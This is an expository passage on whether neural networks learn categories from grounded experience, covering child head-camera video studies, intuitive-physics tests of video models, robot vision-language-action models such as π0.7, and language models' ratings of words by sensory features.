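Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained separate networks on each child's video without labels. Their most successful method cropped each frame in several ways, altered its colours, and trained the network to give all versions similar vectors. They then froze the network and tested it on nine tasks, including naming objects, recognising places and outlining things in photographs, training at most one further layer for each task.

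They compared the scores with those of a network trained in the same way on ImageNet, about 1.3 million internet photographs of 1,000 kinds of thing. On average, S's network reached 70 per cent of the ImageNet network's score, A's 67 per cent and Y's 65 per cent. An untrained network reached 19 per cent. The recordings from all three children total only about 40 days of waking life.

Orhan and Lake also averaged the vectors that S's network produced for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and drew a map of the averages. Breeds of dog lay near one another, and so did birds, vehicles, musical instruments and foods. Because people had already sorted the photographs into classes, the map shows only that related classes have similar averages, not that the network divides things into the same categories as people do. Searching for the photographs nearest to a given one doesn't depend on those classes.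 With S's network, the nearest pictures often showed related things, and even a poor match for an elephant was usually another mammal. With an untrained network, they mostly had similar colours.

The networks trained on the children's recordings relied more on backgrounds and outlines than the network trained on ImageNet did. Networks trained on small samples of ImageNet had the same weakness, so the cause may be a lack of variety. A child sees the same high chair in the same kitchen every day, and nothing in the recordings separates the chair from the kitchen. A second kind of network, trained to complete half-hidden pictures, could continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline but did not draw convincing legs on a dog.

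### Adding what the parents said

A network can group things without having names for them. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network to connect S's video with the speech around him. They used 61 hours of recordings from when he was 6 to 25 months old, containing 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The training method was like CLIP's, but it matched each frame with what someone was saying at that moment instead of with a caption.

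The image-processing part of the network had already learned from S's video alone. Its weights then stayed fixed, except in a final step that could combine its features in new proportions. Training on the parents' words could therefore use visual distinctions the network had already learned, but could hardly create new ones.

The main test covered 22 categories. The network received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching image from four frames of S's recordings. A second test used photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background, most of them unlike anything S had seen.

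| Network | S's recordings | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on S's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| S's image network, with a layer trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

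In one weakened version, shuffling the speech removed almost all of the network's success, so it had learned the names from what people said while things were in view. In the other, replacing the trained image network with an untrained one lowered the score by 24 points, so much of the network's ability to tell things apart came from its training on images.

Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting". That is fair for things in S's home, where the network came within about five points of CLIP after training on 61 hours of recordings. It is much less convincing for the white-background photographs, where CLIP was almost perfect and S's network got more than half right in only 16 of 64 categories. Some of those words were rare in its training data, though, which had 481 examples of "ball" and three of "kayak".

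People said "hand" to S mostly when he was playing with sand, and the network came to match the word with pictures of sand. It could not detect the mistake because it never had to do anything with hands or sand. Its single vector for "stairs", however, matched two separate groups of pictures, one of wooden stairs indoors and one of blue stairs outside. Harnad's critics had argued that no feature is common to all the members of a category, but the network matched both groups to one word without needing such a feature.

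### More children, and a single pass

The result might have been peculiar to S. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech-recognition software to transcribe all three children's recordings, which gave about seven times as many utterances. With 41 categories, the networks for S, Y and A chose correctly 51, 49 and 43 per cent of the time. Networks of this kind depend on adults talking about what the child is looking at. After watching some of A's videos, Vong and Lake suggested that A's network scored lower because A's parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view.

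Using all of S's transcribed recordings, about 3.5 times as much data as before, raised the score on the original 22 categories only a little, to 63.2 per cent. CLIP itself scored 66.7 per cent, which suggests that some of the test pictures are ambiguous.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that such networks learn nothing like a child does, because Vong and colleagues' method goes through the shuffled recordings up to 400 times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), Jiang, Yang and colleagues answered by training a network on S's recordings in their original order. A simple version that trained mainly on new material scored 27.5 per cent, close to guessing. Their own version, which divided the video into events of about three minutes and mixed stored material with new, scored 43.4 per cent, against 57.3 per cent for the shuffled method.

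This is only a partial answer, because the network's memory could hold up to 60 per cent of the stream. When Jiang and colleagues cut the memory to a fifth of that size, the score fell to within a point of simple replay's. Children also remember and return to past events, but no one knows how much detail they keep.

Some psychologists think infants are born able to pick out objects and follow them. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a network that relies on software to do this. The software outlines possible objects in each frame and tracks them for a few moments. The network scored 2.6 points higher than Vong and colleagues' network on a version of the naming test. Such a small gain suggests either that the original network had already learned much of what the outlines provide, or that finding objects was not its main difficulty.

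### Do networks expect objects to behave like objects?

Having a category for balls includes recognising one in a photograph and knowing that it still exists behind a sofa and can't pass through a wall. Psychologists test whether infants know such things by showing them a possible and an impossible event and measuring which they look at for longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to V-JEPA, a video network of the kind LeCun proposed.

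The network receives some frames of a video and predicts the vectors for the frames that follow. Researchers call the average size of its error "surprise". They make two videos that differ in only one event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out or vanishes. The network is right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on a test called IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. A network that predicted pixels and two chatbots that could process video did little better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues broke down the results by principle for a smaller V-JEPA:

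| Principle | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist (IntPhys) | 86% | 51% |
| Objects move along continuous paths (IntPhys) | 86% | 51% |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 84% | 52% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity (GRASP) | 75% | 55% |
| Objects keep their colour; solid objects block one another; collisions | No significant gain | |

Even a version trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys principle they considered. They concluded that a network can learn to understand physics without built-in knowledge of objects. But the scores are best cases, because they chose the number of past frames that gave the highest score for each network and principle.

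Networks did much worse on a later test, IntPhys 2, which adds moving cameras, shadows and more realistic scenes. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, report that the 128-hour network scored 54 per cent. A much larger successor, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours, scored 52 per cent, and their own V-JEPA, trained on video from all three SAYCam children, scored exactly 50 per cent. People score 96 per cent. Part of the problem is memory. In one scene in *IntPhys 2* (2025), V-JEPA's measured surprise rose when a ball rolled into view, but it was no higher almost 200 frames later, when the ball failed to come out from behind a screen.

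A network can also get the right answer from the wrong part of a video. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and measured surprise only there. They tested a V-JEPA partway through training on BabyView, another collection of head-camera video from young children. For 43 of 150 pairs, this local measure and the whole-video measure gave opposite results. In 19 of these, the network was right by the whole-video measure but wrong by the local one. By the end of training the two measures mostly agreed, but accuracy on this test was still close to 50 per cent.

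Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested what a network's surprise score depends on. A simulated ball drops towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and falling further only with the gap. V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher for stopping in both cases, perhaps because a sudden stop is harder to predict than a continued fall. It did not depend on whether anything was there to stop the ball. A test using only gaps would have made the network appear to understand support.

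A fixed surprise threshold for classing events as impossible wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of normal events. A related model, V-JEPA 2, gave even stranger results on other videos. Its surprise tended to rise when a single frame was repeated, which should be the easiest future to predict, and fell when the colours were changed throughout a clip. These tests concern the surprise score more than everything the network has learned. A simple classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's internal states could tell possible from impossible events in new scenes 58 per cent of the time, while the same method found no useful signal in a network trained to reconstruct pixels. This suggests that V-JEPA 2's states contain a little information about physics.

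### Good predictions from the wrong features

Video generators are trained to continue a scene in pixels, and their results often look convincing. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a weakness that this realism could hide. They made pairs of nearly identical first frames with opposite futures, such as a box that hangs a few millimetres too far over a table's edge and one that doesn't. A generator passed only if it produced the right outcome for both.

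The best of the eleven generators, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3 per cent of 300 pairs, less than the 25 per cent that random outcomes would pass. The main fault was ignoring the difference between the two frames in a pair, which makes passing impossible. On the simulated scenes, the generators gave both frames the same outcome in 89 per cent of the clearly judged pairs. When the prompt stated what should happen, Gemini Omni Flash passed 73.7 per cent, so it could often draw the right outcome even when it could not work out what that outcome was.

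The first frames did contain the necessary information. On the 150 pairs based on real scenes, where the best generator passed 31 per cent, a Gemini model that answered in words passed 87 per cent, and a version that wrote code to measure the image passed 93 per cent. Another test made equal-sized changes to a scene, only some of which altered the outcome. The generators changed their predictions about as often when the outcome stayed the same as when it changed. A Gemini model answering in words changed its answer for 61 per cent of the changes that altered the outcome and 15 per cent of those that didn't. The two kinds of model differ in many ways besides their use of language, so these results don't show that language made the difference. They do show that training a network to produce realistic video does little to make it preserve differences of a few millimetres that decide what happens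 next.

A network may predict its data almost perfectly without learning the structure behind it. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force that also applies elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits, given as lists of coordinates, until it accurately predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on a planet. If the network had already represented the orbits in terms of Newton's force, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between sets of solar systems.

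Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test, which is easiest to follow with a board game. Two games can reach the same position through different moves. The researchers assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on a few labelled games, and ask it to label others. They repeat this with many sets of labels and calculate two numbers:

$$R=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{same position}),\qquad D=1-P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{different positions})$$

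A network that generalises according to board positions should have a high *R* and a reasonably high *D*. Networks trained on records of the board game Othello did poorly. They tended to treat different positions as alike if the same moves were legal next.

This matters for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training on game records selects for states that track the board. Such states exist, but if a network generalises by legal moves, its training most clearly selected for tracking legal moves. The orbit result is less damaging to the hope that networks can learn categories from sensor data. A network trained only on orbits doesn't need a concept of force, whereas Newton also had to explain falling objects and tides. But the result does show why accurate prediction alone can't establish which categories a network uses.

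### What people supplied

Each of these experiments relied on choices that people made, and the choices differ a great deal from what a child is given.

| Study | What the network received | What training rewarded | What the test supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan and Lake | One child's view, 137 to 194 hours | Similar vectors for cropped and recoloured versions of a frame | Named classes, and labelled examples for the last layer |
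| Vong and colleagues | 61 hours of S's view, with typed speech | Matching frames with speech from the same moment | 22 categories common in S's home |
| Vong and Lake | Three children's views, with automatic transcripts | The same | 41 categories common to all three homes |
| Jiang and colleagues | S's view in its original order, with a large memory | The same, plus grouping frames by event | The 22 categories |
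| *Objects Before Words* | S's view, with objects outlined and tracked | Matching speech with tracked objects | Categories from S's home |
| Garrido and colleagues | Internet video that people filmed and edited | Predicting vectors for hidden parts | Matched clips, and the best number of past frames |
| Su and colleagues | Three children's views, 472 hours | The same | Matched clips |
| Vafa and colleagues | Exact coordinates, or game records | Predicting the next item | Newton's forces, or board positions |
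| A child | Sight, sound, touch and movement, all day | Whatever evolution built in, which psychologists dispute | No list of categories, but some correction from adults |

Vong and colleagues estimate that their 61 hours are about 1 per cent of the time S was awake during that period. The network also had no touch data, processed single frames rather than continuous movement, and received speech only as typed words. Those words were already separated, though, whereas S had to find them in a stream of speech. The camera on S's head also pointed at whatever interested him, and adults named what he was looking at, so much of the selection was done before training began.

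The parents' speech contains words that already have meanings, as captions do. The cropping and recolouring in Orhan and Lake's method build in the assumption that a thing stays the same kind of thing when it moves across the view or the light changes. This helps the network form categories in general but does not supply a particular one, such as "cup", so it would pass the weaker version of Taddeo and Floridi's condition. A child's eye movements, which also keep changing the view of the same thing, may help in a similar way.

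The test categories can't affect what a network has already learned, only which of its categories researchers notice. Orhan and Lake's networks might group together all the things that appear on S's kitchen floor, and on a test that uses English nouns as categories, that would be scored as a failure to separate toys from shoes.

### What would persuade a sceptic?

An experiment could test whether these categories come from the researchers by changing the world and keeping the researchers' choices the same. Two networks could each learn from video of a different simulated home, with the same training method, camera and amount of video. In one home, round things roll when pushed and square things don't. In the other, striped things roll and plain things don't, whatever their shape. If the first network grouped things by shape and the second by pattern, the difference must have come from the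 recordings. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to find the groups, without training a further layer on labelled examples.

The reverse experiment would keep the same video and change the training method. Orhan and Lake came close by trying three methods on the same recordings, but they compared the methods' scores rather than the groups each network formed. If very different methods produced the same groups, those groups would be unlikely to come from any one designer's assumptions.

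A fair test of physical expectations would combine Hristov and colleagues' ball with Luo and colleagues' pairs. A network trained only to predict video would have to classify the same movement as normal in one scene and impossible in another, and change its prediction in response to a difference of a few millimetres only when that difference changes the outcome. It would have to meet both requirements in new scenes, with a single fixed threshold and all settings chosen before seeing the results. V-JEPA 2 failed the first requirement in November 2026, and the eleven generators failed the second.

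## Does acting in the world add anything to watching it?

The networks in those tests only watched, so they could not push a box towards the edge of a table to find out when it falls. Levine thinks that recordings of other people's actions can supplement a robot's own experience but never replace it, while some of his competitors are relying heavily on video. Psychologists studied a similar question in kittens long before anyone could study it in robots.

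### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them, in pairs, into a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its walking moved a mechanism that carried the other along an equivalent path, so that both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked could tell the deep side from the shallow one, but those that had ridden showed no sign of it. Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to develop visual skills.

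Held's team also fitted people with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift. People whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not, and neither did people who controlled the wheelchair themselves. Held thought that people adapt only when what they see changes with the particular movements they need to correct.

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results, and some found that people adapted just as well to passive movement. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues suggested that boredom explained the riding kittens' results. They gave kittens that could not walk something to hold their attention, either toy cars racing on a track or a go-cart they could drive by lifting their heads to press a switch. The kittens that paid more attention learned to tell the depths apart. So walking is not necessary, though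 even a kitten watching toy cars decides where to look. Roboticists later tried the comparison on a mobile robot whose visual detectors changed with experience. The detectors and the robot's behaviour developed differently when the robot moved itself than when it was moved passively.

Whatever the kitten experiment proves, the carousel kept what the two kittens saw nearly the same, a control that most robot research lacks. A difference between the kittens therefore could not come from one having seen more. When a robot that acts outperforms a network that only watched, the robot has usually also had more data, or data of another kind, so its advantage may not come from acting.

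### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action model usually starts out as a network trained on images and text, which engineers then train on recordings of robots. An early example is Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023). According to *FlowVLA* (2025), these models treat a movement as a sequence of tokens. Engineers divide the range of each movement into small steps and give each step its own token, so the network can produce a movement the same way it produces a sentence.

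A more recent model shows how the parts now fit together. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network of about five billion weights from Levine's company, Physical Intelligence. It works as follows:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, one from the front, one from each wrist and sometimes one from behind. The network also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart.
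2. Part of the network turns the images into vectors. The instruction ("peel vegetables") and the current step ("pick up the peeler") become vectors too, and so do the present and recent positions of the robot's joints.
3. The main part of the network, which began as Google's language and image model Gemma 3, processes all these vectors together, so what it computes for the word "peeler" can draw on the part of the image that shows the peeler.
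4. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses the results to produce 50 commands for the joints. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
5. A simple controller drives the motors towards each position in turn. After 15 or 25 commands, a new set based on fresh images takes over.

The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. During training, the algorithm takes a recorded movement *a* and a list of random numbers *ω* of the same length, and mixes them:

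$$x=\eta\,a+(1-\eta)\,\omega$$

The number *η* lies between 0, which leaves only the random numbers, and 1, which leaves only the movement. The network receives the mixture along with the scene and learns to estimate the difference *a* − *ω*, the direction from the random numbers to the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from new random numbers and shifts them five times, each time by a fifth of its latest estimate. If a joint's random starting value is 0.8 and the right value is 0.3, a perfect network would shift it by −0.1 five times.

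Flow matching solves the problem that LeCun illustrates with the falling pen. If some demonstrators reached around a cup to the left and others to the right, a network that learned to give a single best answer would average the two and hit the cup. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left and others to the right. The repeated passes take time, so *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the movements the robot has just made instead of from random numbers.

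The main part of π0.7 learns about movement by predicting recorded movements written as tokens, much as RT-2 did, and errors in the action expert's output do not change it. Learning to predict movements therefore helps shape the same internal states that handle words and images. In Brooks's robot Herbert, the states that steered the wheels and those that closed the hand were never combined.

### Copying, predicting and practising

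Three kinds of training expose a network to the results of action to different degrees. The simplest is to copy a person who steers the robot. Ai and colleagues also include clumsy and failed attempts, each with a text label for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they always prompt it for quality 5 and no mistakes. They tested the labels by training eight models on laundry folding, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings or all of them, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew and its average quality fell, whereas more data could make a model trained without labels worse.

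Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6* that a robot that only copies demonstrations can at best match them, and that its errors compound. A small slip puts the robot in a position no demonstrator was in, where it is more likely to slip again.

Another kind of training teaches the network to predict what an action will do. According to *FlowVLA*, a copier treats the physics of its surroundings as a "black box", because it learns only which movement goes with which scene. A predictor learns how one scene leads to the next. V-JEPA 2, the video network that did little better than guessing at spotting impossible events, is the best-known case. It first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) then describes further training on only 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, which taught a predictor *P* what a scene would look like after a given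 movement. To use it, a person supplies an image *g* of the desired result. The system imagines many sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to that image:

$$\min_a\ \lVert P(E(x),a)-E(g)\rVert$$

Here *E*(*x*) is the network's vector for the current scene and *a* is a possible sequence of movements. The system could handle objects in places where it had not been trained, and *World Models* (2026) notes that the system needed no reward and no training on the particular task.

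This is good evidence for the value of watching, since the network had more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot recordings. But the 62 hours of recordings were essential, because internet video contains no motor commands and so cannot teach what a given command does to an arm. The recordings did include commands, but people had chosen the movements, so the network learned about action without taking any. It was like the riding kitten, except that it also received a record of the walking kitten's leg movements.

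The last kind of training is practice. π\*0.6, which Physical Intelligence released in November 2025, learned from its own successes and failures. A robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person stepping in to correct it, and a person then marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs one point, and a failure costs many more. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. Ignoring some rescaling, the value *V* of a situation is minus that number. The advantage of a stretch of *N* steps is

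$$A=-N+V_{\text{after}}-V_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the second network estimates that 200 steps remain. After 50 steps it estimates 130, so the advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20, meaning the robot has done 20 steps better than expected. If the robot had fumbled the filter holder and the estimate were still 190, the advantage would be −40. The robot's network trains on both stretches, with "Advantage: positive" added to its input if the advantage passes a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. When the robot is working, the added words are "Advantage: positive".

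Practice more than doubled the tasks completed per hour in the two hardest cases, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by more than half. An espresso counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds without spilling the coffee or dropping the holder. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

### How much of the gain came from acting?

Amin and colleagues compared the practised model with one that had learned the same tasks from demonstrations alone. The practised model therefore had more data about each task, as well as people's corrections, which training always treated as good moves. They also tested two other ways of learning from the same practice data, but those tests compared training methods and did not measure how much the practice itself helped.

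π0.7 raises the same difficulty. When Ai and colleagues left out everything that earlier models had recorded while performing tasks by themselves, the new model did worse on every task they compared. But it also had less to learn from. In a different experiment they did hold the amount equal. They removed either the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks or a random fifth, and only the first removal did much harm to performance on new tasks. Variety therefore matters apart from quantity. No matching experiment replaced the robots' own attempts with an equal amount of human demonstration.

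More surprisingly, π0.7 did not have to practise. Its training data included attempts by π\*0.6 models that had practised, and by copying them it matched those specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and sometimes worked faster. A network can apparently learn much of what another network learned by trial and error, as long as it gets the motor commands along with the pictures.

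Skills also transferred between robots. Ai and colleagues had recorded shirt folding on a small robot with two light arms. They then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with two much larger, heavier industrial arms, on which they had recorded no laundry, and it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience of steering robots, succeeded in 80.6 per cent when they tried the task on the large arms for the first time, and got slightly further through it on average. Operators of the small robot had usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the large arms π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits them better. It had therefore learned more about folding than a list of joint movements.

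The model's success rate is often above 90 per cent on tasks from its training and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. With so much training data, it is hard to establish that a task is new. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's own account of the model, describes how the company searched the recordings after the robot made a fair attempt at cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company found two episodes in which a robot had closed an air fryer, and some outside recordings of a different arm.

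Google has followed a similar course. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), it added robot actions to its Gemini 2.0 model, arguing that a robot must do more than passively understand space and physics. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced a successor that controls a whole humanoid robot, including its legs. The smaller version can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples. Parada gives no success rates, so we can't compare the model with π0.7.

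Developers still disagree about how far watching can go. Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video of people. The company reports a scaling law for human data alone, meaning a regular improvement as the data grows. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to learn tasks from videos of people as their training is scaled up. Three months later, it described a method for improving precise movements through a few hours of a robot's own practice. The two findings are compatible if robots mainly learn what to do from video and use practice to refine how their particular bodies do it. They do not show that practice changes which categories a network has.

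### Does the robot follow the words?

A robot that puts the bowl on the plate when told to might be following the instruction, or it might be repeating what it always did in training when it saw that table. The best models complete about 98 per cent of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), scores above 90 per cent "largely reflect rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set" rather than an understanding of the instructions.

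*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests this by changing one thing at a time. The table gives average success rates for OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, and for OpenVLA-OFT, a version with better fine-tuning.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
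| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Noise in the image | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT performed well against a different background but failed two times in three when its arm started from a different position. This is what one would expect if it had learned a path through space more than how to reach for an object.

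Newer models do far better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average score of 87.8 per cent over all the changes for a model that learns to predict scenes as well as movements, 2.1 points more than π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. The newer model scored 96.2 per cent when the arm started in a different position. New camera positions and large rearrangements of the objects remain unsolved. These averages also depend on how well each model did in the undisturbed scene, so *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each model's change from that score.

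ΔWAM scored 91.2 per cent when the wording of instructions changed, but this is weaker evidence that it understands them than it looks. If a reworded instruction still asks for the same task, a robot that ignores instructions will do as well as one that understands them. A test of whether the words matter has to ask for something other than what the robot would do by habit.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a task they call "Reverse Bussing". In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the test, they told π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Earlier models mostly sorted as they had in training, but π0.7 was much better at following the instruction. It also did better than its predecessors with requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", which require the robot to identify an object from a description.

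In Reverse Bussing, the word "dishes" has to pick out the dishes, because habit alone would send them to the tub. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add that this link between the word and the dishes counts as reference only if training kept it because it led to success.

In a second reversal, however, the training data showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave, and the researchers asked π0.7 to do the opposite. It needed help from another network, which drew an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. That network had learned mostly from images and videos on the web. So when habit was strongest, connecting the words to the right movement depended on a network that had learned mostly by watching.

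### What a camera cannot record

Some things about an object cannot be seen. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies teaching humanoid robots from video were collecting the wrong data. He had insisted in 1990 that intelligence needs physical grounding. He concedes that language models succeeded without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need, but he thinks hands are different.

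His argument starts from speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the three great successes of learning from raw data. He says the data was not really raw in any of them. Engineers had long known how to record sound, images and text so that people far away could use them, and they built that knowledge into the first stages of processing. No one has developed a comparable way to record touch, send it to someone else and play it back.

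Touch matters because people rely on it constantly. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles once she has one, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

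The videos show that people use touch, but not that hands need it. The woman did light the match, even though her lifelong habits depended on feeling and she had no time to learn new ones. A robot that had never had touch might find another way to light one.

Later results partly support this. Brooks had cited fifteen challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, including hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. π0.7 can make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt inside out and drive through a door without such fine-tuning. It uses two-fingered grippers and receives no input from touch sensors. Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal a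 plastic bag with a five-fingered hand.

Folding laundry is a weaker counterexample, because Holson had already explained that a robot can fold a shirt by opening and closing its hands and watching the result, with a precision of one to three centimetres. Making espresso is a better one, because the robot has to press down the coffee and lock the holder into the machine. The robot may get some information about force indirectly, since the network receives the positions of its joints, and these stop short of where the controller is driving them when something blocks an arm. None of this amounts to the human dexterity that Brooks said robots would not learn from video.

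Some information that matters for grounding words exists only where a hand touches an object. A network could learn from video that people strain when they lift a full suitcase, and so connect "heavy" with the look of effort, but it would have no state for the weight itself. The advantage here comes from having the right sensors, though, and the learner need not be the one who acts. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that holds a robot hand parallel to a person's own. The person moves both, and sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record what they touch. Another network could learn from those recordings without moving anything.

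### A carousel for robots

An experiment to isolate what acting contributes would have to copy the design of the kitten carousel experiment. Three networks of the same design could train for the same number of hours on data from one robot.

| Network | Camera images | Commands, joint positions, touch and outcomes | Who chooses the movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes | Yes | The network itself |
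| Passenger | Yes | Yes | The driver |
| Spectator | Yes | No | The driver |

If the passenger did better than the spectator, the body's signals would have added something to the images. If the driver did better than the passenger, choosing the movements would have added something more.

The experiment has a problem that Held and Hein did not face. If the driver and the passenger started with the same weights and trained on the same recordings in the same order, they would end up identical. The researchers would have to start them from different weights and repeat the experiment several times. Any advantage for the driver would then come from training on its own mistakes. A driver that tends to knock cups over with its left finger collects many recordings of that error and can learn to stop. A passenger that would have knocked them over with its right finger learns little from those recordings.

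Robot success rates alone would not settle the matter, since a network can get better at gripping objects without getting better at categorizing them. The researchers could teach all three networks the same new words from a few examples, including some for properties that aren't visible, such as "heavy" or "slippery". They could then give instructions that conflict with habit, as in Reverse Bussing. Each network would need the same brief training in controlling the arm before the test, or the spectator network would fail because it had never learned which command moves which joint.

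The stress tests change only what goes into a network. A researcher could also find the internal state that distinguishes heavy objects from light ones, alter it while the robot reaches for an empty box, and see whether the arm braces for a full one. If the arm did so in the driver and the passenger but not in the spectator, the body's signals would have given the word "heavy" something to connect to that images had not. If it happened only in the driver, Held and Hein's conclusion would hold for robots, whether or not it holds for kittens.

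## How much of what the senses teach can be learned from text?

A robot with no sense of touch could still learn something about weight from text, because people often write that suitcases are heavy and feathers are light. Researchers can measure how much of this knowledge text contains by testing language models trained only on text. For comparison, they can use ratings that psychologists had already collected by asking thousands of people how strongly they associate each of many words with a smell, a sound or a hand movement.

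### Rating words by the senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four language models to rate English words on 18 features that people had rated in two earlier surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the features have no direct tie to the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. Six measure how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they act on it with the feet, hands, mouth, torso or the rest of the head. The models rated 5,553 words on the first seven features, and the comparison with human ratings on the other eleven used 4,442 of those words.

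GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini also trained on images. Questions about the models' own experience produced replies that a language model has no body, so the researchers asked what "human beings" experience instead. Someone who has never been able to smell could answer that question correctly for coffee. High agreement would show that a model can learn from text which senses go with which words, but not that it has any state for the smell itself.

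Xu and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for the use of the hands.

A stricter test measured whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on non-sensory features (four models on seven features), the researchers found no sign that the model agreed less. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement because people seldom describe how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, but the ratings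 don't show which explanation is right.

### Did images help?

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly for features connected with sight. Xu and colleagues ranked the 18 features by how strongly people's ratings for each one correlate with their ratings for vision, from ease of imagining (0.69) down to taste (0.01). This ranking accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

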